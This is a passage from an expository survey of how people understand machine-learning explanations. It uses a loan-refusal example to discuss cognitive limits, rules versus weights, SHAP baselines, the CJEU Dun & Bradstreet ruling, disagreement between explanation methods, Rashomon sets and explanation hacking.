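The same arithmetic can show when to add a detail. Suppose there is a one in five chance that she can't find a job but could clear her debt and find a co-signer. A letter that mentions only the job then has an expected reward of 0.8, and one that also mentions clearing the debt and finding a co-signer has an expected reward of 1. The letter should include this second route unless reading about it lowers her reward by more than 0.2.

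Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows the real situation and wants only to help, but a bank might prefer a letter that ends the correspondence. Their model also doesn't determine how much effort a letter takes to read, so someone has to supply that number. Experiments with readers give some idea of what increases that effort.

### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, looked for explanations that leave people worse off. They used a program that learns winning strategies for noughts and crosses as logical rules, which they translated into text and pictures. They measured

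effect of the explanation = accuracy after studying examples with it − accuracy after studying examples without it

They propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first concerns learning. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a strategy by searching among possible sets of rules for one that fits. The number of possible sets is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

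where n is the number of rules in the strategy, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions a rule can have. In their game, m was 4 and both p and j were 2, so each extra rule multiplies the total by 32. Two rules allow 1,024 possible sets, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. If a strategy takes a group of people beyond the number they can search, Ai and colleagues expect the explanation to do harm.

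The second limit is the effort of using the strategy once a person has learned it. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person has to process. A board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares, and finding a single legal move comes to 34. They expect no benefit if applying the strategy takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with minimal knowledge of the game. Similarly, a letter that showed the loan applicant how to add her points would probably not help her, because she can add four numbers without it.

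Three early trials showed no consistent effect. Most adults already play noughts and crosses well, and Ai and colleagues think the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren in one trial. They therefore disguised the game as one where players take turns claiming one of nine territories, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

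Ninety people recruited online played this version. Ai and colleagues analysed 58 whose first scores were near the average, 29 in each of two groups. Both groups practised on nine positions and learned which move was right, but only one received explanations. These used the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's pieces in a line whose third place is empty.

| Position | Strategy in the explanation | Result with explanations |
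|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Complete a line | No clear difference |
| Winnable in two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better play than without (p = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and reach a position winnable in two | Play got worse (p = 0.005) |

The results fit both limits. An explanation doesn't make it easier to complete a line, the two-move strategy is short and saves effort, and the three-move strategy takes seven rules to write out in full. When Ai and colleagues asked players to describe their strategies, nobody in any group described the three-move one well. Ai and colleagues suggest that people who learned part of it did worse than people who had worked out their own approach.

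This is good evidence that a correct explanation can harm its reader, but weaker evidence for exactly how many rules a reader can handle. Ai and colleagues inferred from the written descriptions that the online players could handle two rules and a group of students could handle four, then used those figures to explain results from the same experiment. Each limit is also based on one kind of position, and the three-move positions were the hardest in other ways too. The separate student trial had only nine people in its main comparison, too few to settle the matter.

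People may be able to follow a long strategy if they learn it in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught an efficient sorting method to people with no background in programming. Participants understood sorting better if they learned one of its steps, merging two sorted lists, before learning to sort rather than after. A bank with a complicated model could similarly explain what the model's points mean before explaining how they combine.

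### Length, names and omissions

Many explanations fall well inside these limits, and a longer one mostly just takes more time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments with sets of rules that varied in length, in the number of new concepts and in how often conditions recurred. All three kinds of complexity slowed people down, and they liked longer explanations less. Accuracy changed much less, though it tended to fall slightly as the rules got longer. The participants seem to have made up for the difficulty by taking more time. Paid volunteers' accuracy may therefore overstate how well loan applicants would do, since applicants can give up.

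Naming a recurring combination of conditions can slow readers down, although it is commonly recommended. For example, a bank could call applicants "unsupported" if they have no steady job and no co-signer, and then use that word in its rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes how a name makes rules shorter but gives the reader another idea to process. In the 2018 experiments, readers consistently took longer when concepts were named, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that naming would save time. Accuracy may have risen slightly with the number of new concepts, so a name might still be worthwhile if the reader will use it often. In a single letter, the bank would do better to write "no steady job and no co-signer".

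*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, 2018) argues that people may find a longer rule more convincing than a shorter one, all else being equal. The paper reports about 3,000 judgments from a crowdsourcing study and relates them to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a part of it. If this is right, a bank could make its letter more persuasive by adding "and you have no co-signer" to a reason that was already complete. The paper measures plausibility by whether a user would accept the explanation, but a reader can accept a rule without being able to use it.

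*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) compares two ways to shorten an explanation, in an experiment with explanations drawn from logical rules. Removal omits irrelevant details, as when a bank leaves out the applicant's credit history because it has no bearing on the refusal. Clustering merges details whose differences don't matter. The bank's records might distinguish seasonal work, casual work and unemployment, for example, although the model treats all three as "no steady job".

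Clustering improved people's understanding, possibly because it gave them a category they could apply to other cases. Removal reduced their effort but did not significantly improve their accuracy, possibly because it only gave them less to read. Neither method significantly raised their confidence.

### Weights against rules

Two common ways to display a whole model are as weights to add up, like the loan model's points, and as the rules of a small decision tree. Some earlier studies favoured weights and others favoured rules. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason with each format to try to explain why the results differed.

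They trained neural networks to classify wines as low or high in quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. They explained each network through two surrogates, one with weights and one with rules. First they asked 24 students to think aloud while doing two tasks. In one, the students predicted the network's output, which is a forward simulation test. In the other, they changed a single feature to get a different output, which is a counterfactual one. The students used seven strategies:

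| Task | Display | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Multiply values by weights and roughly add up the largest results |
| Predict | Weights | Skip the arithmetic and judge from which features look high or low and which way they push |
| Predict | Rules | Follow the tree from its first question to an answer |
| Change | Weights | Work out how far the total is from the threshold and divide by a feature's weight |
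| Change | Weights | Move an influential feature until the total feels different |
| Change | Rules | Push a feature past the cut-off in one of the tree's questions, usually the first or last |
| Change | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people online over 27,600 trials. Each person learned from weights, rules or a mixture. In some trials the explanation was on the screen, and in others people had to work from memory.

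Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the prediction task, which had two possible outputs. People given rules predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree and 63.9% from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them, probably because it is easier to remember roughly which way alcohol pushes the prediction than to remember a series of cut-offs.

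The better display depended on the data. For mushrooms, rules scored higher than weights (78.7% to 65.6%) when people could see the display. For wine, weights scored higher than rules (72.3% to 63.9%) when people worked from memory. Rawshan and colleagues point out that the effects of the mushroom features were less like a simple sum, which suits a tree. But the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, so the way the features combine may not fully explain the difference.

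### Modelling the reader

To explain these differences, Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of the reader, called CoXAM. It has three parts:

1. *Memory.* Each weight or part of a rule is an item that becomes easier to recall with frequent and recent use. Recall fails if the item is too faint.
2. *Decision.* The model turns what it has read or recalled into evidence for an answer. Stronger evidence gives faster and more accurate choices.
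3. *Choice of strategy.* The model learns from experience which strategy is likely to be worth using.

For the arithmetic strategy, the strength of the evidence is

|sum of the contributions| / sum of their sizes

In the loan case, the applicant's job contributed −1.5 to her total compared with an average applicant, her debt −1, her co-signer −0.5 and her credit history +1. These contributions sum to −2, and their absolute values sum to 4, so the evidence for refusal is 2/4 = 0.5. If all four had had the same sign, it would have been 1, and the answer would have been easier to see.

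The third part uses

value of a strategy = chance of a correct answer − γ × time it takes

where γ is how much the person minds spending time. Harding and colleagues' speaker makes nearly the same trade when choosing what to say. In CoXAM the reader makes it as well, and may choose a quick method even when the explanation would support a better one.

Across conditions, CoXAM's simulated accuracy on the prediction task was close to people's, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. Rawshan and colleagues had fitted CoXAM to each participant's answers, so this shows that it can reproduce those participants' behaviour, but not that it could have predicted the behaviour of new people. By its estimates, rough arithmetic was right 48.1% of the time for wine, where the numbers were large, while judging by eye was right 73.3% of the time. For mushrooms, arithmetic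 was more accurate, at 62.7% compared with 52.8% for judging by eye.

These results describe only people who could already use the displays, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, almost half of everyone who took it. The results may not hold for all bank applicants, since a bank can't exclude those who misunderstand its letter.

### Why changing a decision was harder than predicting one

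People did worse at changing an output than at predicting one. For wine, they changed the output successfully 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the displays did not differ significantly. Success rates on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half the predictions right, whereas a random change may rarely work. But there are also reasons to think changing an output is harder.

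A person can predict an output by working forward from the features, but to change it she has to work back from the output she wants to a feature. With weights, she has to estimate the total, how far it is from the threshold, and how much of that gap one feature could close. The students could do this with the weights in front of them, but did not attempt it from memory. They sometimes chose a feature that couldn't close the gap even at its most extreme value. The loan applicant would have the same problem if she chose her debt, which can add only 2 of the 3 points she needs.

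Many people avoided the work by repeating an earlier change. CoXAM attributed about 43% of the trials with rules to this strategy, which was quick but succeeded least often.

The explanations caused part of the difficulty. They were surrogates whose thresholds did not match the network's, so people could follow the tree correctly and still fail. In the simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, because a feature that had only just passed the surrogate's threshold might still be on the wrong side of the network's. People given rules tended to make small changes, which may be why they did so badly with wine.

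This is a strong reason for a bank to calculate which changes would help an applicant, instead of leaving the applicant to work them out from the points table.

### Better understanding and better decisions

Asking people to predict or change a model's output tests whether they understand the model. Many people who read explanations have a different task, such as deciding whether a payment is fraudulent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SHAP explanations help with such decisions. In the study, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

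Every reviewer saw the case and the model's risk score. In most cases, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences based on them. They decided whether there was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The eight versions of the Shapley values differed in what they substituted for a feature treated as unknown. The loan refusal's original scores used the "uniform" version, in which every possible value is equally likely. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for other influences, such as the difficulty of the case. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average for clarity.

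| What replaces an unknown feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value, with equal chance | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from a real case, kept together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from real cases, each chosen separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar real cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
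| Values from an altered case with a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from real cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the three that used the average, similar cases or altered cases raised confidence substantially. With similar cases, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater than without an explanation, while accuracy was almost the same.

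Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. The risk is real, but to demonstrate automation bias, they would need to show that explanations made people accept more wrong scores, not just that people felt more confident. The accuracy results are also imprecise. For the best version, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about three-quarters in the odds of a correct decision. The study doesn't rule out a useful gain, but it gives no sign of a consistent one.

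The audit also tested common technical measures of a good explanation, such as how quickly the model becomes uncertain when someone removes the top-ranked features. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the scores on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, which fits Fürnkranz's argument that shorter explanations can be less convincing. But the screen always showed four bars, so the audit didn't test the effect of reading a shorter explanation.

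In other experiments, explanations did improve performance. The game players won more positions after learning the two-move strategy, people predicted the mushroom network better when they could see a tree, and Confalonieri and colleagues' volunteers did better with trees built from general concepts. Each explanation contained what people needed to answer the question. The tree gave a prediction for nearly every mushroom, and the two-move strategy was a correct way to win.

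A Shapley chart shows why the model gave a payment a high score, not whether the payment is fraudulent. Reviewers in the control condition already had the score, so the chart could improve decisions only if reviewers used it to notice that the model had relied on something irrelevant or mistaken, and then overruled the model. The child-welfare screeners knew enough to do this when they objected to the effect of missing birth dates. Most of the audit's participants had little experience of the subjects they were judging, so they were probably less able to do it.

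The loan applicant is deciding what to do about the refusal, not whether the bank should lend. An explanation of the model is directly relevant to her decision because her next application will go through the same model. The change task in Rawshan and colleagues' study comes closest to her situation, but its participants moved sliders for wines and mushrooms and had no stake in the outcome.

### What European law asks for

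She may also decide to challenge the refusal, as the Austrian customer in the phone-contract case wanted to do. The Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), describes her case in more detail than the press release.

The credit assessment company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment that led to the refusal had found the opposite. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. In machine-learning terms, the explanation was simple enough to follow but apparently unfaithful.

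At the other extreme, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and the exact ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company used. The court rejected both a bare algorithm or other complex formula and a detailed description of every step of the automated decision. A company must still provide an explanation when the process is complex.

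This rules out some of the most complete explanations a program can produce. An explanation with more than 100 steps, like those for the logic puzzles, would probably fail even if every step were correct. It is less clear whether a four-line points table would fail, because the judgment refers to a complex formula and the table is simple. The bank could avoid the question by sending the table with a sentence about the steady job.

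The Court of Justice had suggested such a sentence only as one possibility, and left the Austrian court to decide whether it would be enough. It would spare the customer the task that Rawshan and colleagues' participants found so hard. But she might still be unable to act on it, since the data the expert listed included her date of birth, address and sex, and she cannot change her age to get a phone contract.

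But the court required an explanation mainly so that people could express their point of view and contest the decision, not so that they could get approved next time. If the customer learned that she would have got the contract with a different date of birth, she couldn't use that to get approved, but she could use it as a ground for complaint. Under the goodness formula, the same explanation could therefore have no value for someone planning a new application but a lot for someone deciding whether to complain.

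She still needs to know that the sentence is true of the system that assessed her, and she can't run that system herself. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret or contain other people's data, it must give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The authority or court can compare the company's explanation with the real procedure even if she isn't shown the details.

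## Why analysts reach different explanations of the same model

Even if every sentence in the bank's letter is true of the loan model, an expert who examines the same model could write a different letter that is also true. Doran and colleagues attributed such differences to analysts' background knowledge, but there are other causes. A decision can have several correct reasons, analysts can use methods that address different questions, two people can read one chart differently, and the data may support more than one model. More careful work would correct a misreading, but it wouldn't settle which of two correct reasons an analyst should give.

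### Several correct reasons

One analyst might tell the applicant, "You have no steady job and your debt is high." Another might say, "You have no steady job and no co-signer." Each pair of facts is enough on its own to explain the refusal. Either analyst could check the other's explanation against the points table and accept it, so they don't disagree about the model.

The applicant might still respond differently to the two letters, paying off her debt after the first or finding a co-signer after the second. Neither step would be enough for approval, though the letters didn't promise that it would be.

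The more features an applicant lacks, the more reasons an analyst can choose from. An applicant with none of the four features has four sufficient reasons: no job and high debt; no job and a short credit history; no job and no co-signer; and high debt and a short credit history. An analyst could give only the last reason, without mentioning that she has no job.

### Different baselines

Analysts who use Shapley values must choose whom to compare the applicant with. Her original scores compared her with a random applicant. Suppose an analyst instead compares her with someone who has all four features, and replaces that person's features with hers one at a time. Credit history scores 0 because the two people don't differ in it. The other three features can change in six orders, and in each order exactly one change turns approval into refusal. Losing the job does so in four orders, so it scores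 −4/6. High debt and losing the co-signer each do so in one order, so each scores −1/6.

The analyst could also choose someone whom the bank only just approved, with exactly 5 points. The last two rows of this table use two such people:

| Compared with | Steady job | Debt | Co-signer | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random applicant | −0.39 | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
| Someone with all four features | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
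| Someone with only a steady job and a long credit history | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone with everything except a steady job | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Every row is correct for its own comparison. The last row explains why the bank treated her differently from the neighbour who got a loan without a job. Her missing job gets 0 there because he has no job either. An analyst who printed those scores without mentioning the neighbour would seem to say that her lack of a job didn't matter.

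The second row has the same sizes as the corrected Shapley values, which count only guarantees, because features in the loan table can only add points. If the bank would refuse her even with every unknown feature in her favour, it would refuse her whatever those features were. The two calculations could differ in a model where more of a feature sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

### Different methods

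Krishna and colleagues found in interviews that data scientists often encounter disagreement between explanation methods and lack an efficient way to make sense of it (cited in *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026).

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, measured how much three explanation methods disagreed about a working fraud detector. The model scored payments to an online retailer using 111 features. The researchers explained its scores with SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%.

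Two random lists of six would share only about 5% of their features, so the methods agreed more than they would have by chance. But a customer whose payment looked suspicious could still have received two lists that were mostly different. Some of the difference arose because LIME's lists varied less from payment to payment. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features across all the payments and listed one of them 90% of the time, while TreeInterpreter used 107.

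Jesus and colleagues also had three professional fraud analysts review payments with each method's explanations. The analysts were right 56.5% to 59.7% of the time, with no significant difference between methods, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer any of them. The analysts decided fastest with TreeInterpreter, but speed isn't evidence that its six features were the right ones.

Methods can also conflict because they measure different things. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built a display that compares three attribution methods with the rules inside a random forest. They trained the forest on records of 1,000 German borrowers, each labelled a good or bad credit risk. All the methods linked savings of less than 100 marks with bad risk. For one feature, the borrower's other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

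The display shows how many of the forest's rules use a feature, including rules that apply to very few borrowers. An attribution measures how far the feature moves the prediction. A feature can therefore appear in many rules but have little effect on most borrowers' predictions. An analyst who calls a feature "important" needs to say which measure she means.

Even two estimates of the same quantity can differ. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, but TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees, while KernelSHAP uses samples of the model's outputs. In the German data, both methods showed that being very young counted towards bad risk. For most other ages, TreeSHAP showed clear effects while KernelSHAP showed almost none.

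### Looking for regions of agreement

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between attribution methods to two properties of models and data. One is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The other is correlation between features, which some methods take into account and others ignore. Their example is a model with the formula

output = 3 × x₁ × x₂ + x₃ + 2 × x₄

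where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal chance. A method that averages over x₂ gives x₁ an effect of 0, because the positive and negative cases cancel. A method that keeps the actual value of x₂ gives it 3 × x₁ × x₂. If an analyst looks only at cases where x₂ is 1, both methods give 3 × x₁. Similarly, x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is higher, so a method that accounts for correlation credits x₄ with part of the effect of x₃. Looking separately at each value of x₃ removes that difference.

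GRANITE searches for such divisions automatically. It splits the data with a small decision tree, choosing the splits that most reduce the disagreement between two chosen methods. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals. Across the whole dataset, the methods disagreed about the hour of the day, partly because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. One split reduced the disagreement to between 21% and 42% of its original level, depending on the model and the methods compared, and up to three successive splits reduced it to between 2% and 16%.

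Splitting the data into regions works well when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoother changes may need many regions, which makes the result harder to read.

In the loan example, the bank refuses every applicant with no steady job and high debt, so any method that compares these applicants only with one another gives every feature a score of 0. The methods agree, but the reason for the refusal is now in the description of the region, not in the scores. The analyst could equally have chosen the region of applicants with no steady job and no co-signer, and the methods would have agreed there too. Analysts could therefore still disagree about this applicant, but over which region to choose instead of over the scores.

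### Different readings of one display

Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same scores. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports interviews with 20 students who thought aloud while using five features to predict a model's output, such as the quality it would assign to a wine. Each student worked with two of three displays. One showed only the features, another added importance scores, which had a size but no sign, and the third added signed attributions, which showed which output each feature favoured.

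The students read the unsigned scores in three ways:

- Some looked at the features with the largest scores and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Some used earlier cases to guess which output each feature favoured, then added up the scores with those signs.
- Some ignored the features' values and looked for patterns in the scores alone, such as one output whenever a certain feature had the longest bar.

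The last strategy is unreliable because a feature can have a large score whether its value is high or low. Some students became confused and stopped using the scores. With signed attributions, everyone used the same strategy of adding up the bars, or at least the largest ones.

Suppose the bank gave two analysts a chart of the refusal without plus or minus signs, showing 0.39 for employment, 0.10 for debt and 0.06 for the co-signer. One analyst might assume from experience that a co-signer makes a lender more confident. The other might have seen co-signers mainly on risky applications and decide that a co-signer counts against an applicant. Both would have read the numbers correctly, but they couldn't tell from the chart which of them was wrong unless it had a minus sign next to each number.

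The interviews are good evidence that people guess when the signs are left out. They don't show that adding signs makes people agree on an explanation, because the students were predicting outputs, not explaining them. Two analysts who add up the same signed bars could still choose different bars to cite in a letter.

### What analysts already know

There is less direct evidence about background knowledge. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues had three specialists use their display on weather data. The two visualisation experts related the rules to the attributions more easily than the meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods. All three found it easier to see which features mattered than to work out why the model made a prediction. The study included only one meteorologist, so this is only weak evidence that analysts' training affects what they can learn from the display.

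The fraud analysts had similar jobs and used the same system, but reached different decisions. Jesus and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.41 with the payment data alone and −0.02 when the analysts also saw the model's score. Adding explanations raised it to 0.15 with SHAP, 0.30 with TreeInterpreter and 0.53 with LIME. LIME may have produced the most agreement because its explanations repeatedly listed the same features. But these figures come from a small set of shared payments, perhaps too small to rank the methods.

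None of these experiments gave the same explanation to people with different knowledge of the subject and compared the reasons they wrote. Doran and colleagues' example of such a difference is plausible, and the loan label "employment" shows how it could happen. A direct test could give lenders, social workers and statisticians the same points table, ask each group to write letters explaining the refusal, and count the claims that only one group makes. It should also count how many of those claims are about the model, since a statement about why jobless people default may be background knowledge presented as a finding.

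### When the model could have been different

So far, every analyst has been explaining the same points table. But the bank could have ended up with a different model, which creates a separate problem. Suppose it had instead considered a rule that approves anyone with a steady job and either low debt or a long credit history.

The rule gives the same decision as the points table for 15 of the 16 possible applicants. They differ only on an applicant who has no job but has the other three features, whom the table approves and the rule refuses. If the bank's records include no such applicant, analysts can't tell from the records which model is better.

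Both models reject the applicant, but under the new rule her lack of a job is a sufficient reason by itself. Her debt and lack of a co-signer don't affect the decision. The advice to her changes too, because clearing her debt and finding a co-signer would get her the loan under the points table but not under the rule.

A Rashomon set is the group of models that perform about equally well on a task. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and divides the choices that lead a developer to one model over another into three types, though real choices usually mix them. A choice is intentional if the developer knows what it will do, such as using a simple model so that people can read it. It is conventional if the developer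 follows habit, for instance by keeping popular settings. It is arbitrary if nobody can predict its effect, as with the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices.

An analyst's explanation can be true of the bank's model and still depend on a developer's arbitrary choice. The explanation is still faithful, because the bank used that model. But its dependence on an arbitrary choice weakens any claim that it shows why people like the applicant fail to repay.

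### How much the explanations differ

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how often models that give the same answer get different explanations. Krishna and colleagues had compared explanation methods on a fixed model, whereas this study used one method, Shapley values, to compare models. Thackshanaramana B trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on each of 24 datasets. When all five gave the same prediction, the study compared the feature rankings of each pair of models.

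In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In about three-quarters of the comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed.

On one dataset, a tree-based model and a logistic regression predicted whether people had high incomes. For people who received the same prediction from both, the main features were marital status, family relationship and occupation in the tree-based model, and education, sex and age in the logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have had a reason to investigate the logistic regression but might have passed the tree-based model.

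Thackshanaramana B attributes the gap to the kinds of pattern each model can represent. A tree can learn that education matters more for people with long experience, but a logistic regression without extra features can only give education and experience separate weights, even with more data.

That explanation is reasonable, but the study calls the models "prediction-equivalent" based on selected cases. All five gave the same prediction in only 68% of cases, so they were different models that happened to agree on those cases. Different explanations of them may therefore have been correct.

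The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, which sometimes gave different estimates for the same model in the German credit data. When Thackshanaramana B used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 0.26 to 0.08. LIME's linear approximations may hide real differences, so neither figure is clearly right.

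### Whether the differences are real

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether models with different explanations also behave differently. They trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. When two models' explanations ranked different features first for the same case, the researchers changed each feature slightly to see whether each model responded more strongly to the one its own explanation had ranked first.

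With SHAP, two models had different top features in 10% of comparisons on the house data and 12% on the wine data. In 76% of those house comparisons and 66% of those wine comparisons, the models' responses did not match the difference between their explanations. LIME gave nearly all the models the same top feature. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

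This is a useful warning that not every difference between SHAP scores reflects a difference between models. But the test changes one feature at a time, while a Shapley value also includes what happens when several features change, so a correct Shapley value could fail this kind of test. For example, the loan applicant's debt has a correctly calculated score of −0.10, but changing her debt alone wouldn't change the decision.

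Spieker and colleagues also note that the Rashomon effect was unusually weak on these two datasets. All the house-price models in the final set came from one family, and the wine models came from two. A study with a wider mix of models might find more differences that are real.

### Choosing a model for its story

If several models perform equally well, a developer can pick the one with the most convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "x-hacking" for this. In the paper's example, the explanation for a loan rejection is income under one model and credit history under an equally accurate one. A lender facing questions about either factor could use the model that points to the other, and all its explanations would be faithful.

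Woźnica and colleagues measure how much freedom a set of models leaves for this. They define

explanation hackability = 1 − largest share of near-best models that rank the same feature in their top k

where k is the number of top features that the analyst considers. For example, if no feature is in the top three of more than 40% of the models, hackability is 0.6. If every model has the same feature in its top three, it is 0.

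They used this formula to compare AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that automatically train many models and recommend the best. On 28 datasets, AutoGluon's near-best models mostly shared at least one important feature, and typical hackability was close to 0 when the researchers kept only models very near the best. H2O's hackability scores were higher and more varied. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers capped H2O at 20 models and measured importance differently for some of them.

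The story can also be manipulated without losing performance when the score is 0, contrary to what Woźnica and colleagues write, because the formula requires only one feature on which all the models agree. A steady job is the most important feature in both the points table and the bank's alternative rule, so this pair would score 0. The bank could still choose the alternative rule to avoid telling people that their debts counted against them. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the complete explanations and find out which models the bank had rejected and why.

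### Fixed conventions

The simplest way to make analysts agree is to have them all use the same model, method and baseline, and report the same number of reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one such convention, which researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for credit refusals. The convention groups related features, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's score among the groups. The refusal notice then names the groups with the largest shares.

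If the reference is an applicant with all four features, this procedure would divide up the points in the loan table instead of the decision. The missing job would account for 3 points, the debt for 2 and the lack of a co-signer for 1. A notice with two reasons would list the job and the debt. This convention would settle the two analysts' argument in favour of the first, although a co-signer matters exactly as much as low debt for this applicant.

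Shanklin and colleagues consider which parts of the convention are justified by the purpose of a refusal notice, which is to explain why the bank did not approve an applicant and help her see where she fell short. They argue that this purpose supports comparing her with someone close to the standard for approval rather than with an outstanding applicant. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a more favourable profile, with each feature at the 75th percentile.

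The argument rules out some baselines but leaves more than one. In the loan table, someone with a steady job and a long credit history exactly meets the standard, and so does someone with everything except a job. Comparing the applicant with the first person puts all the blame on the missing job, while comparing them with the second puts none on it. Analysts could adopt the rule of choosing whichever reference needs the fewest changes, which would be the first, but they would have to defend that rule.

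The purpose of an explanation does even less to determine which one to give when features act together. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the first two features, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either unnamed problem would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named one. If the applicant's credit use were recorded wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

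An analyst could rank features by the effect of changing each one alone. This fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives no weight to either problem. A bank can choose a ranking method and announce it in advance, so that it can't pick whichever explanation looks best in each case. But the applicant should know that the reasons she is given depend on that method as well as on the model.

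### Reporting all the reasons, or what they share

The bank could avoid choosing between the original applicant's two sufficient reasons by reporting both. Reporting every sufficient reason is impossible for Subercaseaux and colleagues' linear model with 1,000 features. Each reason there consists of the first feature and any 250 of the others, so the number of reasons has more than 200 digits.

The bank could report only the facts that all the reasons share. For the original applicant, that is her lack of a job. This explanation is short and useful, but lacking a job doesn't guarantee refusal, because someone without one can still get 5 points. The bank would have to present it as the fact common to every reason, not as a complete reason.

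This approach gives an empty explanation for the applicant with none of the four features, even though she has the most reasons for being refused. Three of her four sufficient reasons include the missing job, but the fourth is high debt and a short credit history, so no fact appears in all four.

The same approach can be used across models. Thackshanaramana B proposes a reliability score for each case, equal to the average correlation between the feature rankings of models that give the same prediction. The study found that when the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth had an 89% probability of agreeing with their explanation, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana B suggests reporting the explanation when the score is high and warning of uncertainty when it is low.

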